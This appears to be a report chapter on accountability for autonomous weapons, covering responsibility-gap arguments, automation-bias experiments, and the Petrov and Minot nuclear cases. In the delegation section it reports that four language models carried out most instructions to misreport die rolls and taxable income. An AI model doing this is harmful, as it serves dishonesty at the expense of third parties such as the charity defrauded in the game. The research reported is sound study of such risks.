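The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that rewording the law would not solve the problem, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers holding the designers, the commander or the machine responsible, and finds a problem with each. The designers may have disclosed the weapon's limits, and its choices may depend on experience they did not control. The commander did not determine what the weapon would choose, so blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control them fully but are not responsible for what they do. He concludes that using them is unethical.

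Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about the law in 2015. It found no plausible way to close the accountability gap and therefore called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI.

Sparrow's argument about the commander is not very convincing in the worked case. Although the commander did not choose the truck, he chose to run a 55 percent risk of at least one wrongful attack. It is fair to make him justify that risk and to blame him if he can't. Wood (2024), in *Reply to "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence"*, argues more generally that in almost all cases a person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

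A defender of Sparrow could reply that this case is too easy because someone had measured the error rate. Suppose the munitions kept learning after the tests, so that the 2 percent figure no longer described them. The commander could not have predicted what they would do, but he would be at fault for using a weapon he could not predict. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that nobody may lawfully or ethically use a system that people cannot reliably understand in its operational context, and that the chain of command is culpable if it authorises one.

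Sparrow's argument applies best when honest and suitable tests gave everyone good reason to trust a weapon, and it then failed in a way no one could have foreseen. Nobody deserves blame for that failure, but it does not follow that using the weapon was unjust. Cruise missiles are not unjust weapons just because a well-made one eventually malfunctions.

John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) argues that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. Danaher expects them to keep looking as robots cause more of the harm, but he thinks neither the robots nor their makers will be suitable to punish. He worries that the public will turn to scapegoats or lose faith in the law.

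The family's relatives may well feel this way even if the commander did everything right. Danaher's worry therefore still applies when nobody is found to be at fault, and such a finding may even make the problem worse. But Zemari Ahmadi's relatives also saw nobody punished after the strike in Kabul, where people made every decision. Autonomous weapons could make this frustration more common, but they are not its only cause.

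### Why punishing the machine achieves nothing

The munition that killed the family was destroyed in the explosion, but a weapon that survived would be no more suitable for punishment. Deterrence works on people who can foresee a penalty and change their conduct to avoid it. An engineer can train a weapon with a numerical penalty for attacking civilians, which may lower its error rate. But this is part of building the weapon rather than a punishment, because the engineer would apply the same penalty to a weapon that had never harmed anyone.

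The idea that an autonomous weapon could deserve punishment fails for a different reason. A person deserves punishment if he could have acted otherwise and understood, or should have understood, that he was doing wrong. The punishment must also be bad for him. Nothing suggests that a targeting program understands what a family is, and deleting it takes away nothing it wants. Rethinking SLIC lists punishment and deterrence among the goals of justice that do not apply to autonomous weapons.

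Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, writes in *War Torts* (2016) that the usual reasons for punishing people, which also include incapacitation and rehabilitation, apply poorly to robots. Those two have rough equivalents, since an army can ground the remaining munitions and developers can retrain the software. Both measures could save lives, but neither requires finding the machine guilty. An order to destroy the whole stock might deter the people who had paid for it.

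### Heller's reply and Bo's answer

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier. Heller (2023) argues that bias, fear and exhaustion distort real soldiers' decisions, and that machines will eventually comply better with the law of armed conflict. He applies the same comparison to accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the accountability gap from autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

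If human crews attacking the same launchers misidentified 4 percent of their targets, they could expect to make 1.6 wrongful attacks in 40 engagements, twice as many as the munitions. If more than half of the crews' errors were honest and reasonable mistakes, the crews would also cause more deaths for which nobody was to blame than the munitions would. In practice, the proportion of errors that went unpunished could be much higher, since the casualty files from Iraq and Syria contain no record of discipline. On these numbers, Heller's argument is strong, and an army would need a very good reason to choose the human crews.

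The 4 percent is invented, however, and Bo doubts that anyone has the real figure, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that militaries have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Missed shots do kill civilians, but a soldier can also shoot accurately at the wrong truck, so data on shooting accuracy cannot replace the missing error rate.

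Heller also argues that the state that wants to use the weapon bears the burden of showing that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that situation. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. The commander's 2 percent figure would not meet it, because the report doesn't cover human crews or the farming district.

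Bo's main answer is that an existing gap is no reason to accept another. She suspects that militaries often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process, in which everyone can blame somebody else. She also denies that human and machine errors can be cleanly separated. In the worked case, workers who labelled the training images may have left out farm vehicles, the procurement official may have accepted tests on an empty range, and the commander sent the munitions into a farming district. Each contributed to what the log would record as a machine error.

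She is right that investigators should look at everyone who shaped the attack. But even if an army could not divide the errors between people and software, it could still make the comparison that matters most to Heller, which is how many civilians die for each launcher destroyed with and without the munitions. That would leave open who should answer for the deaths. Bo wants courts to rethink what counts as the criminal act, the guilty mind and the cause. But she does not say how large a foreseeable risk must be before taking it becomes a crime, which a commander who had seen the 2 percent figure would need to know.

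### Gaps that institutions create

Filler argues that any accountability gap from AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" by armed forces, because a commander who delegates the execution of an attack is still responsible for it. The US Navy applies the same reasoning when it relieves a captain who was asleep during a collision, because she is responsible for how well the crew works without her. Filler also warns against confusing a record with accountability. The munition's log could show which pixels it classified as a launch tube, but somebody would still have to answer for sending it there.

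An army that took this view could require the commander to accept the 2 percent in writing before the first launch and to give his reasons for preferring the munitions to artillery. It could also name the official who accepted the tests. When the family died, both would have to explain themselves, and a superior could relieve either of them without proving a crime. Holland Michel suggests asking whether any new technology will lead to people in the organisation being held more or less accountable. By that test, an army with these rules could use autonomous munitions and be more accountable than the strike cell in Kabul was.

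Filler's claim is too broad if it includes criminal guilt, because no regulation can give the commander an intent he did not have. Such a regulation could also tempt the army to have a junior officer sign for a risk his superiors had already decided to take, which would make him a moral crumple zone. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the United States Naval Academy, instead proposes a political conception of collective responsibility. That spreads the burden more fairly, but a collective cannot go to prison, and each member may feel very little responsibility.

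### Liability without fault

Crootof notes that autonomous weapons can do things that look like war crimes even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. For such cases she proposes "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state would have to pay compensation even if no individual was criminally liable. She models this on accident law, which developed when industrial machines began injuring people in large numbers. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea so that states would also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

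This would help the family's relatives more than any criminal charge. They would have to show that the state's munition killed the family, but not what the commander knew, and the state could no longer defend itself by arguing that 2 percent was a reasonable risk.

Having to pay compensation could also give the army a reason to reduce the risk of wrongful attacks. If each wrongful attack cost $1 million in compensation, the army could expect to pay $800,000 for the operation, or $20,000 per munition. Halving the error rate would save $10,000 per munition, which the army could weigh against the cost of better software.

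A rich state might treat compensation as the price of carrying on, and the relatives might still want to see someone punished. States would also have to agree to pay, including those whose courts now turn such claims away. If the national treasury paid, the officers who chose the munition and accepted its error rate might never notice the cost, so the compensation would have to come out of their service's own budget to work as an incentive.

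## Experiments on whether being answerable changes decisions

An officer who expects to have to explain a strike may check the target more carefully. Much of the argument for leaving lethal decisions to people depends on this effect, but records of real strikes seldom show whether it occurred. Psychologists can test for it directly by telling only some participants that they will have to justify their decisions, then comparing how well each group does. But these experiments can't put anyone's life or career at risk, and most participants are students.

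### When accountability makes people think harder

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments available at the time and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how it is arranged.

Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose preferred answer they don't know. It also helps if they believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and will judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

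People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to adopt that view without thinking the question through. Those who find out only after making a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it. Even when accountability makes people think more carefully, it can worsen their judgement, because they pay attention to more information, including details that should not affect it.

Military arrangements often fall short of these conditions. American planners in February 2026 knew that their superiors wanted an overwhelming first attack on Iran. An inquiry after a strike cannot improve that strike, and it gives the people who ordered the attack a reason to defend themselves. It can improve the next strike if officers expect another inquiry when they start planning. A lawyer who questions every target beforehand and has no preference for yes or no comes much closer to what Lerner and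 Tetlock describe.

Professionals may also respond differently from students. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or what the people they answered to would find acceptable. A staff officer who briefs a general probably has more to lose by displeasing his audience than a copywriter does, so the second effect could well be stronger in a military headquarters.

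### Automation errors in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much people rely on a fallible machine. Eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying an airliner. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

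The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. Researchers call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's advice against other evidence. The students with the aid also had six opportunities for commission errors. They followed the wrong advice 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

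The students with the aid underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They may simply have stopped looking at the gauges. They still handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the students without the aid, so a rule to ignore it would have made them worse at the task.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They made students accountable for different aspects of a simulated flight and counted both kinds of error. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same benefit.

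This matters to armed forces because they choose what their officers answer for. A headquarters that praises its staff for the number of targets they produce each day makes them accountable for output. The experiment gives no reason to think that this would make anyone check a recommendation more carefully, and it could easily make them less careful.

A small experiment on combat identification supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched images for targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. With so few participants, the result needs repeating. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins considers it unclear whether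 earlier findings on accountability apply to present-day automation.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly test scenarios. Telling some pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

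One explanation for the pilots' results is that airline pilots already answer for their flying, so a researcher's instruction adds little. If so, the experiment is not evidence against accountability in the profession itself. The link between feeling accountable and checking does not prove that one causes the other, since a conscientious pilot may do both, and the researchers found the link only when they went back over the data after the experiment. The instruction's lack of effect is still hard to dismiss, because military officers resemble these pilots more than they resemble students.

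### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied reliance on AI by surveying 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in the cities of China and Russia. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

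Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI tended to distrust the algorithm, while those with slightly more tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance was weaker among those who knew most, but the experiment included few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly.

A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3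 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when the AI's advice was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public's figures were almost the same in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

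Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The surveys took place three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time. The cadets also came from one country, while the public sample came from nine. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent, barely better than chance, so the public had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores deals with part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

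Kahn and colleagues' other main result, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, looks doubtful. They take it as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of a machine's recommendations. They cite the Vincennes as an example, although Aegis had only tracked the airliner, not identified it. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 AI-advised trials in total, and the analysis contains 1,592. The analysis therefore probably includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice and who had no reason to change it.

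The same flaw would not undermine the finding on automation bias. A participant can switch to a wrong answer only if the first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, which would have given them more opportunities to be misled, yet they followed wrong advice less often.

Neither survey tested accountability, because respondents did not have to explain their answers. Experiments on serving officers remain scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for similar work with mid-career and senior officers. They also cite Paul Lushenko, who in 2025 published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military, and read his research as evidence that some military respondents trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. Officers'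 stated views on oversight are weaker evidence than a count of the wrong recommendations they accept.

### Delegation and vague instructions

A person who hands a task to a machine may also feel less responsible for the result. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that rewards lying. In two experiments with 597 and 801 Americans, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The true total was 35, so reporting a six every time earned an extra 25 cents.

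Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them. In the larger experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly identical in both.

| How the participant reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each number | 95% |
| By writing rules | A number to report for every possible roll | About 75% |
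| By choosing training data | One of three sets of examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | A point on a dial from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could be vague about what they wanted the program to do. The odds of honesty were about 13 times higher in the first experiment, and 20 times higher in the second, among people who reported in person or wrote rules than among those who chose data or set a goal. Someone who writes a rule to report every two as a six has explicitly asked for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and deny, perhaps even to themselves, that they asked for a lie.

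The researchers' way of counting honesty probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so participants who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and about half of the people choosing among three sets of examples also picked a dishonest one. The explanation that vagueness protects people's self-image is plausible but unproven. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

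Orders to a targeting system can be similarly vague. An officer who lowers the score above which Lavender lists a man as a target names nobody, and neither does a commander who demands more targets per day. The comparison is limited because the participants lied for small sums and knew that nobody would question them. An army could remove some of the vagueness by making the officer write down how many people the lower score is expected to add to the list and how many of them are likely to be civilians.

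In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die-rolling task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a second game, they reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and people to declare 85.0 percent, a small difference.

The agents differed far more. People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60 percent of them in the tax game and 95 percent with the die. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. General reminders about honesty were much less effective on most of the models. Developers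 have since replaced all four, and newer models may refuse more often.

Human subordinates can stop an improper order by refusing it, and they can testify about it later. A commander who gives the order to software loses both safeguards unless someone has designed it to refuse improper orders and kept a record. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would help an investigator.

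Delegating decisions to a machine does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed about 41 percent of their decisions to a language model when their partners could not tell, and payoffs did not fall. The danger seems greatest when people profit from a wrong they would rather not state explicitly.

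### Whom the public blames

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys on public blame for decisions about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would endanger a child, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Participants read that a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had made the choice, and then rated how much blame that decision-maker deserved.

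About 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 percent about the drone. Those who were comfortable held the AI, the drone and the human pilot to the same standard, and more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead. But they tended to blame the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this pattern did not hold for the machines.

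Malle and colleagues trace this to the chain of command. Participants thought a pilot's superiors had justified the launch, but did not readily see a machine as part of that hierarchy. If officers expect this kind of blame, they have a reason to fire, as Rogers may have had after what happened to the Stark's captain. But the surveys measured reactions to a short story, and people might judge a real pilot very differently after seeing pictures of a dead child.

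People also object to giving machines such decisions. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral choices in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

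Opposing a weapon is different from having a view about who should answer for it, but opposition gives governments a political reason to keep a person nominally in charge of each strike, even if that person has only 20 seconds to look at the target's name. That person could easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over it.

### What carries over to military command

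The accountable students in Skitka's experiments could catch the machine's errors by checking gauges that were always right. But according to officials, the reviewers at Minab all relied on one outdated entry. Accountability is unlikely to prevent errors when an army gives its officers no independent information to check against.

Officers also need time to use that information. Accountability seems to work mainly by making people think harder, which a Patriot crew with a minute to decide can barely do. The officers who chose the automatic mode and designed the crews' training had years to think. If the laboratory findings hold in armed forces, accountability should do more good among those who choose modes, thresholds and review times than among the operators who work within them.

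The experiments are better evidence for questioning officers about their decisions than for punishing them. Participants typically expected to explain themselves to a researcher, who could not demote or imprison them. No experiment described here separates the effect of having to explain a decision from the effect of a penalty.

An army could investigate much of this in its own exercises by giving staff officers a targeting aid with a few planted errors and randomly assigning the officers to three groups. The first group would expect a board from another command to ask how they had checked each target, the second would expect it to ask how many they had approved, and the third would expect no questions. Counting the planted errors each group let through would test whether Skitka's result holds for the people to whom it matters most. Repeating the exercise with less time per target would show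 how quickly any benefit disappears.

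## The Petrov false alarm (1983) and the Minot warhead error (2007)

Nuclear forces control their people more tightly than most other parts of the military do, although almost nobody in them has had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, came closer than most in 1983, when a computer falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. In 2007, American airmen flew six nuclear warheads across the United States without knowing it. Nobody was hurt either time, but the 2007 error helped end the careers of the Air Force's civilian and military heads.

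### Controls on people who handle nuclear weapons

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or the means to launch one, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and a second crew elsewhere must normally do the same before a missile can launch.

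Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders screen people who work with nuclear weapons. They look at each person's health, finances, conduct, and use of alcohol and drugs, and people must report anything that might disqualify them. A commander can decertify someone without a trial, which withdraws their permission to do this work. Commanders do this for anything from indiscipline to poor performance, according to ABC News' *17 Air Force Officers Have Nuke Launch Keys Revoked* (2013), though officials thought it unusual for one unit to lose so many officers at once. Inspectors also test whole units, and a wing that fails can lose its certification for nuclear missions.

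Penalties can be severe even when no harm was possible. In July 2008, three launch officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while in charge of launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force reprimanded and decertified them, cut their pay for two months and sanctioned six other officers, including two squadron commanders. The codes were out of date. The magazine reported that the Air Force later discharged the three anyway, on the orders of its civilian secretary.

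### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that ran Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and the computer reported a launch from the United States. By Petrov's account, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Four more warnings followed within minutes.

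Procedure required Petrov to report an attack to headquarters at once. Headquarters would then inform the general staff, and the general staff would inform the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would approve any retaliation, according to DePastino, writing for an American veterans' group. After about five minutes, Petrov instead correctly recorded a system malfunction. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such signals had failed, according to RFE/RL.

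Petrov gave different reasons at different times. He insisted until the end of his life that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). He also told interviewers that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, that he distrusted a system the military had rushed into service, and that ground radars showed nothing. His gut feeling could well have come from knowing these things.

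### How much depended on Petrov

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular version, in which Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Accounts disagree about what he did. DePastino says he did nothing, and an article in the National Security Archive's collection says he decided not to notify his superiors. Petrov himself told the BBC in 2013 that he had telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. If so, his superiors knew about the alarm and could have overruled him.

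It is also doubtful that a report of an attack would have led to a launch. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet commanders would have waited for ground radars to confirm the satellite warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar point in 2006, when an American group honoured Petrov in New York, though the mission, unlike Podvig, had an interest in presenting Soviet command as safe. Still, a report from Petrov would have reached a sick and suspicious leader who had only minutes to think. Petrov stopped a false report from reaching people who might have believed it, though he probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly.

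Engineers could build the requirement for radar confirmation into an automated system. They could also program it to flag a warning of only five missiles as suspect, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Petrov thought of it during the alarm.

### Did accountability help him?

According to the National Security Archive's article, Petrov was certain that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". Passing on the alarm was therefore the safe choice for his career. Calling it false was risky, and the risk was greatest if he was right. A full attack might have left nobody to punish him for being wrong, but after a false alarm his superiors would be alive to ask why he had departed from procedure.

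Petrov seems to have understood that he could be punished. WGBH quotes him as saying "If they imprison me, OK," and he explained that he refused to be the cause of a third world war. By his own account, he followed his judgement despite the prospect of being held accountable, out of a sense of responsibility that no superior had imposed. The evidence for this is his own memory, and he told the story publicly only after a Soviet general's memoirs revealed it in the 1990s.

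Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely, praised him and promised him a reward that never came. Then they reprimanded him for his paperwork and reassigned him. RFE/RL reports that Petrov believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and the scientists behind the system. He retired early, though he denied that the army had forced him out. His judgement was correct, but a colleague who faced the next alarm would have had little reason to copy him. The US Navy, by contrast, gave Rogers a medal after he shot down an airliner.

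### How six warheads left Minot

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana so that it could eventually scrap them. The missiles travelled in sets of six on pylons, the mountings that attach them to the wings of a B-52 bomber, and they should have carried dummy warheads. Someone at Minot substituted one pylon for another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) traces the error to the squadron's habit of working from informal slides. The swap was on the slides but not in the signed schedule, which the crews followed when they collected the pylons on 29 August. As a result, they collected six missiles that still had nuclear warheads.

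Any of five checks should have caught the Minot warhead error, according to *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007).

1. Airmen in the storage area did not examine all the pylons.
2. The crew of the trailer began hooking up the pylons while the inspection was still going on.
3. The trailer crew did not verify the payload, which meant shining a flashlight through a small window in each missile.
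4. The munitions control centre did not consult a database that would have shown that one pylon was not ready.
5. The next morning, the bomber's radar navigator checked only one missile, on the other pylon.

Some people came close to noticing the error. The correctly prepared pylon had two sheets of printer paper marking it as ready, while the other had none. One airman, who had seen nobody inspect the second pylon, asked the colleague beside it whether it was "good to go" and took his word when he said yes. Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that a deputy maintenance chief spotted a discrepancy in the pylon's number but never told his supervisor.

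The bomber stood at Minot overnight, then flew 1,400 miles to Barksdale and stood there for about nine hours without a special guard. That evening an airman who had come to unload it looked through one of the windows and saw a live warhead. For 36 hours, nobody had noticed the six weapons were missing. They were never armed, and the Air Force said they were always secure. But Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell conceded to Levin that Minot's flight line had lacked the extra security that nuclear weapons require, and that the pilots hadn't known what they were carrying.

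The two-person rule offered little protection because nobody realised the weapons were nuclear. Involving several people may even have made things worse, since each could assume that another had checked, much as the reviewers at Minab were reassured by one another's confidence.

Inspections had given no warning either. Minot usually received favourable reports, but an Air Force review found that units could learn of an inspection as much as 18 months ahead and often chose their best people for it. The inspectors may therefore have seen how well a unit could perform when it prepared, rather than how it worked day to day. The navigator told investigators that he had been trained to do only a spot check.

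Reporters repeatedly asked Major General Richard Newton, who gave the briefing, what the airmen had told investigators about why they skipped the checks. He kept answering that they had lacked attention to detail, which describes what they did without explaining it. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the inquiry was meant both to find the root causes and to "assign reasonable accountability". An airman who admits to an investigator that everyone skips a step could be giving evidence against himself and his friends, so trying to assign accountability in the same inquiry may have made the root causes harder to find.

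### Who paid for it

Kristensen writes in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* that the public might never have heard of the flight without Michael Hoffman, a reporter for *Military Times*. The Air Force had told the president and the defence secretary promptly, but it usually refuses even to confirm where nuclear weapons are. Over the following year, the consequences affected every level of the service.

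| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| 90 people with nuclear duties | Temporary decertification; the Air Force later restored some |
| 13 people | Action under the military criminal code |
| Commander of Minot's munitions squadron | Relieved soon after the flight |
| Three colonels: a wing commander and two group commanders | Relieved in October 2007 |
| Air Force secretary Michael Wynne and chief of staff General T. Michael Moseley | Resigned in June 2008 at the defence secretary's request |
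| Six generals and nine colonels | Letters of reprimand, admonishment or counselling in September 2008, over the Taiwan fuses |

Investigators of the Minot error found that about 25 people had failed to perform a duty, far fewer than the Air Force had decertified. The Air Force first barred everyone who might have been involved from handling nuclear weapons, then worked out who was at fault. Decertification is therefore partly a safety measure that a commander can use before knowing who is to blame.

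The Air Force's top leaders resigned after a second error. In 2006 the military had mistakenly sent Taiwan four assemblies that arm and fuse nuclear warheads. They contained no nuclear material, and officials discovered the mistake only in March 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate. Donald concluded that both incidents came from a gradual erosion of standards and weak oversight by the Air Force's leaders. Gates said the Taiwan error "clearly was the trigger" for his decision, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008). He thought disciplining colonels and generals alone would not solve the wider problem, and complained that the Air Force's leaders had not started a thorough investigation themselves.

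This was arguably hard on Wynne and Moseley. Donald traced the decline back at least ten years, before either man took his post, and Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the Taiwan shipment largely a failure of the Defense Logistics Agency, which is not part of the Air Force. But Gates held them responsible without claiming that they had caused the errors, just as the Navy holds a captain responsible if the ship runs aground while he is asleep. They also had more power than anyone else in the service to change its priorities.

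The disciplinary letters of September 2008 show how accountability can conflict with fixing the problem. *Air Force Disciplines 15 Senior Officers in Nuclear Nose Cone Fiasco* (Garamone, 2008) reports that the Air Force left two of the admonished generals in command because it needed them to fix the missile force. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that the Army also disciplined two of its generals.

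The Minot error ended far more careers than the Kabul strike, which killed ten people. This is partly because officials regard nuclear weapons as uniquely dangerous, and partly because fault was much easier to prove. Investigators can verify whether a checklist was completed, but an officer who fires on the wrong car can say he made an honest judgement. The military therefore punishes mistakes in storage and transport more reliably than mistakes in deciding whom to kill.

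### Fear of failure at Malmstrom

After Minot the Air Force put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new headquarters, Global Strike Command, and tightened its standards. General Robert Kehler, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told reporters in 2013 that "perfection is really the standard". That year, missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were sending one another the answers to their monthly proficiency tests.

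Agents came across the answers on officers' phones during a drug investigation. The cheating had lasted from November 2011 to November 2013, and an inquiry confirmed 79 of the 88 cases it reviewed. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 28 officers had both sent and received answers, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing. In October 2013, while the cheating continued, inspectors at Malmstrom "found zero errors or deficiencies", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A wider review that year had rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional", according to PBS.

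The officers cheated to score 100 percent, because commanders sometimes used the scores as the only basis for promotion. The pass mark was 90 percent, and the head of Global Strike Command, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, said that all of them could have reached it without cheating. Nuclear airmen believed that any error could end their careers. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Wilson blamed an unhealthy emphasis on perfection and a "marked fear of failure, which kept Airmen from identifying their weaknesses".

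Malmstrom is good evidence that harsh discipline can encourage concealment, but the officers were also competing for promotion. A milder service that promoted people for perfect scores might have had the same problem. Whatever the cause, commanders could no longer use the tests to identify which officers needed more training.

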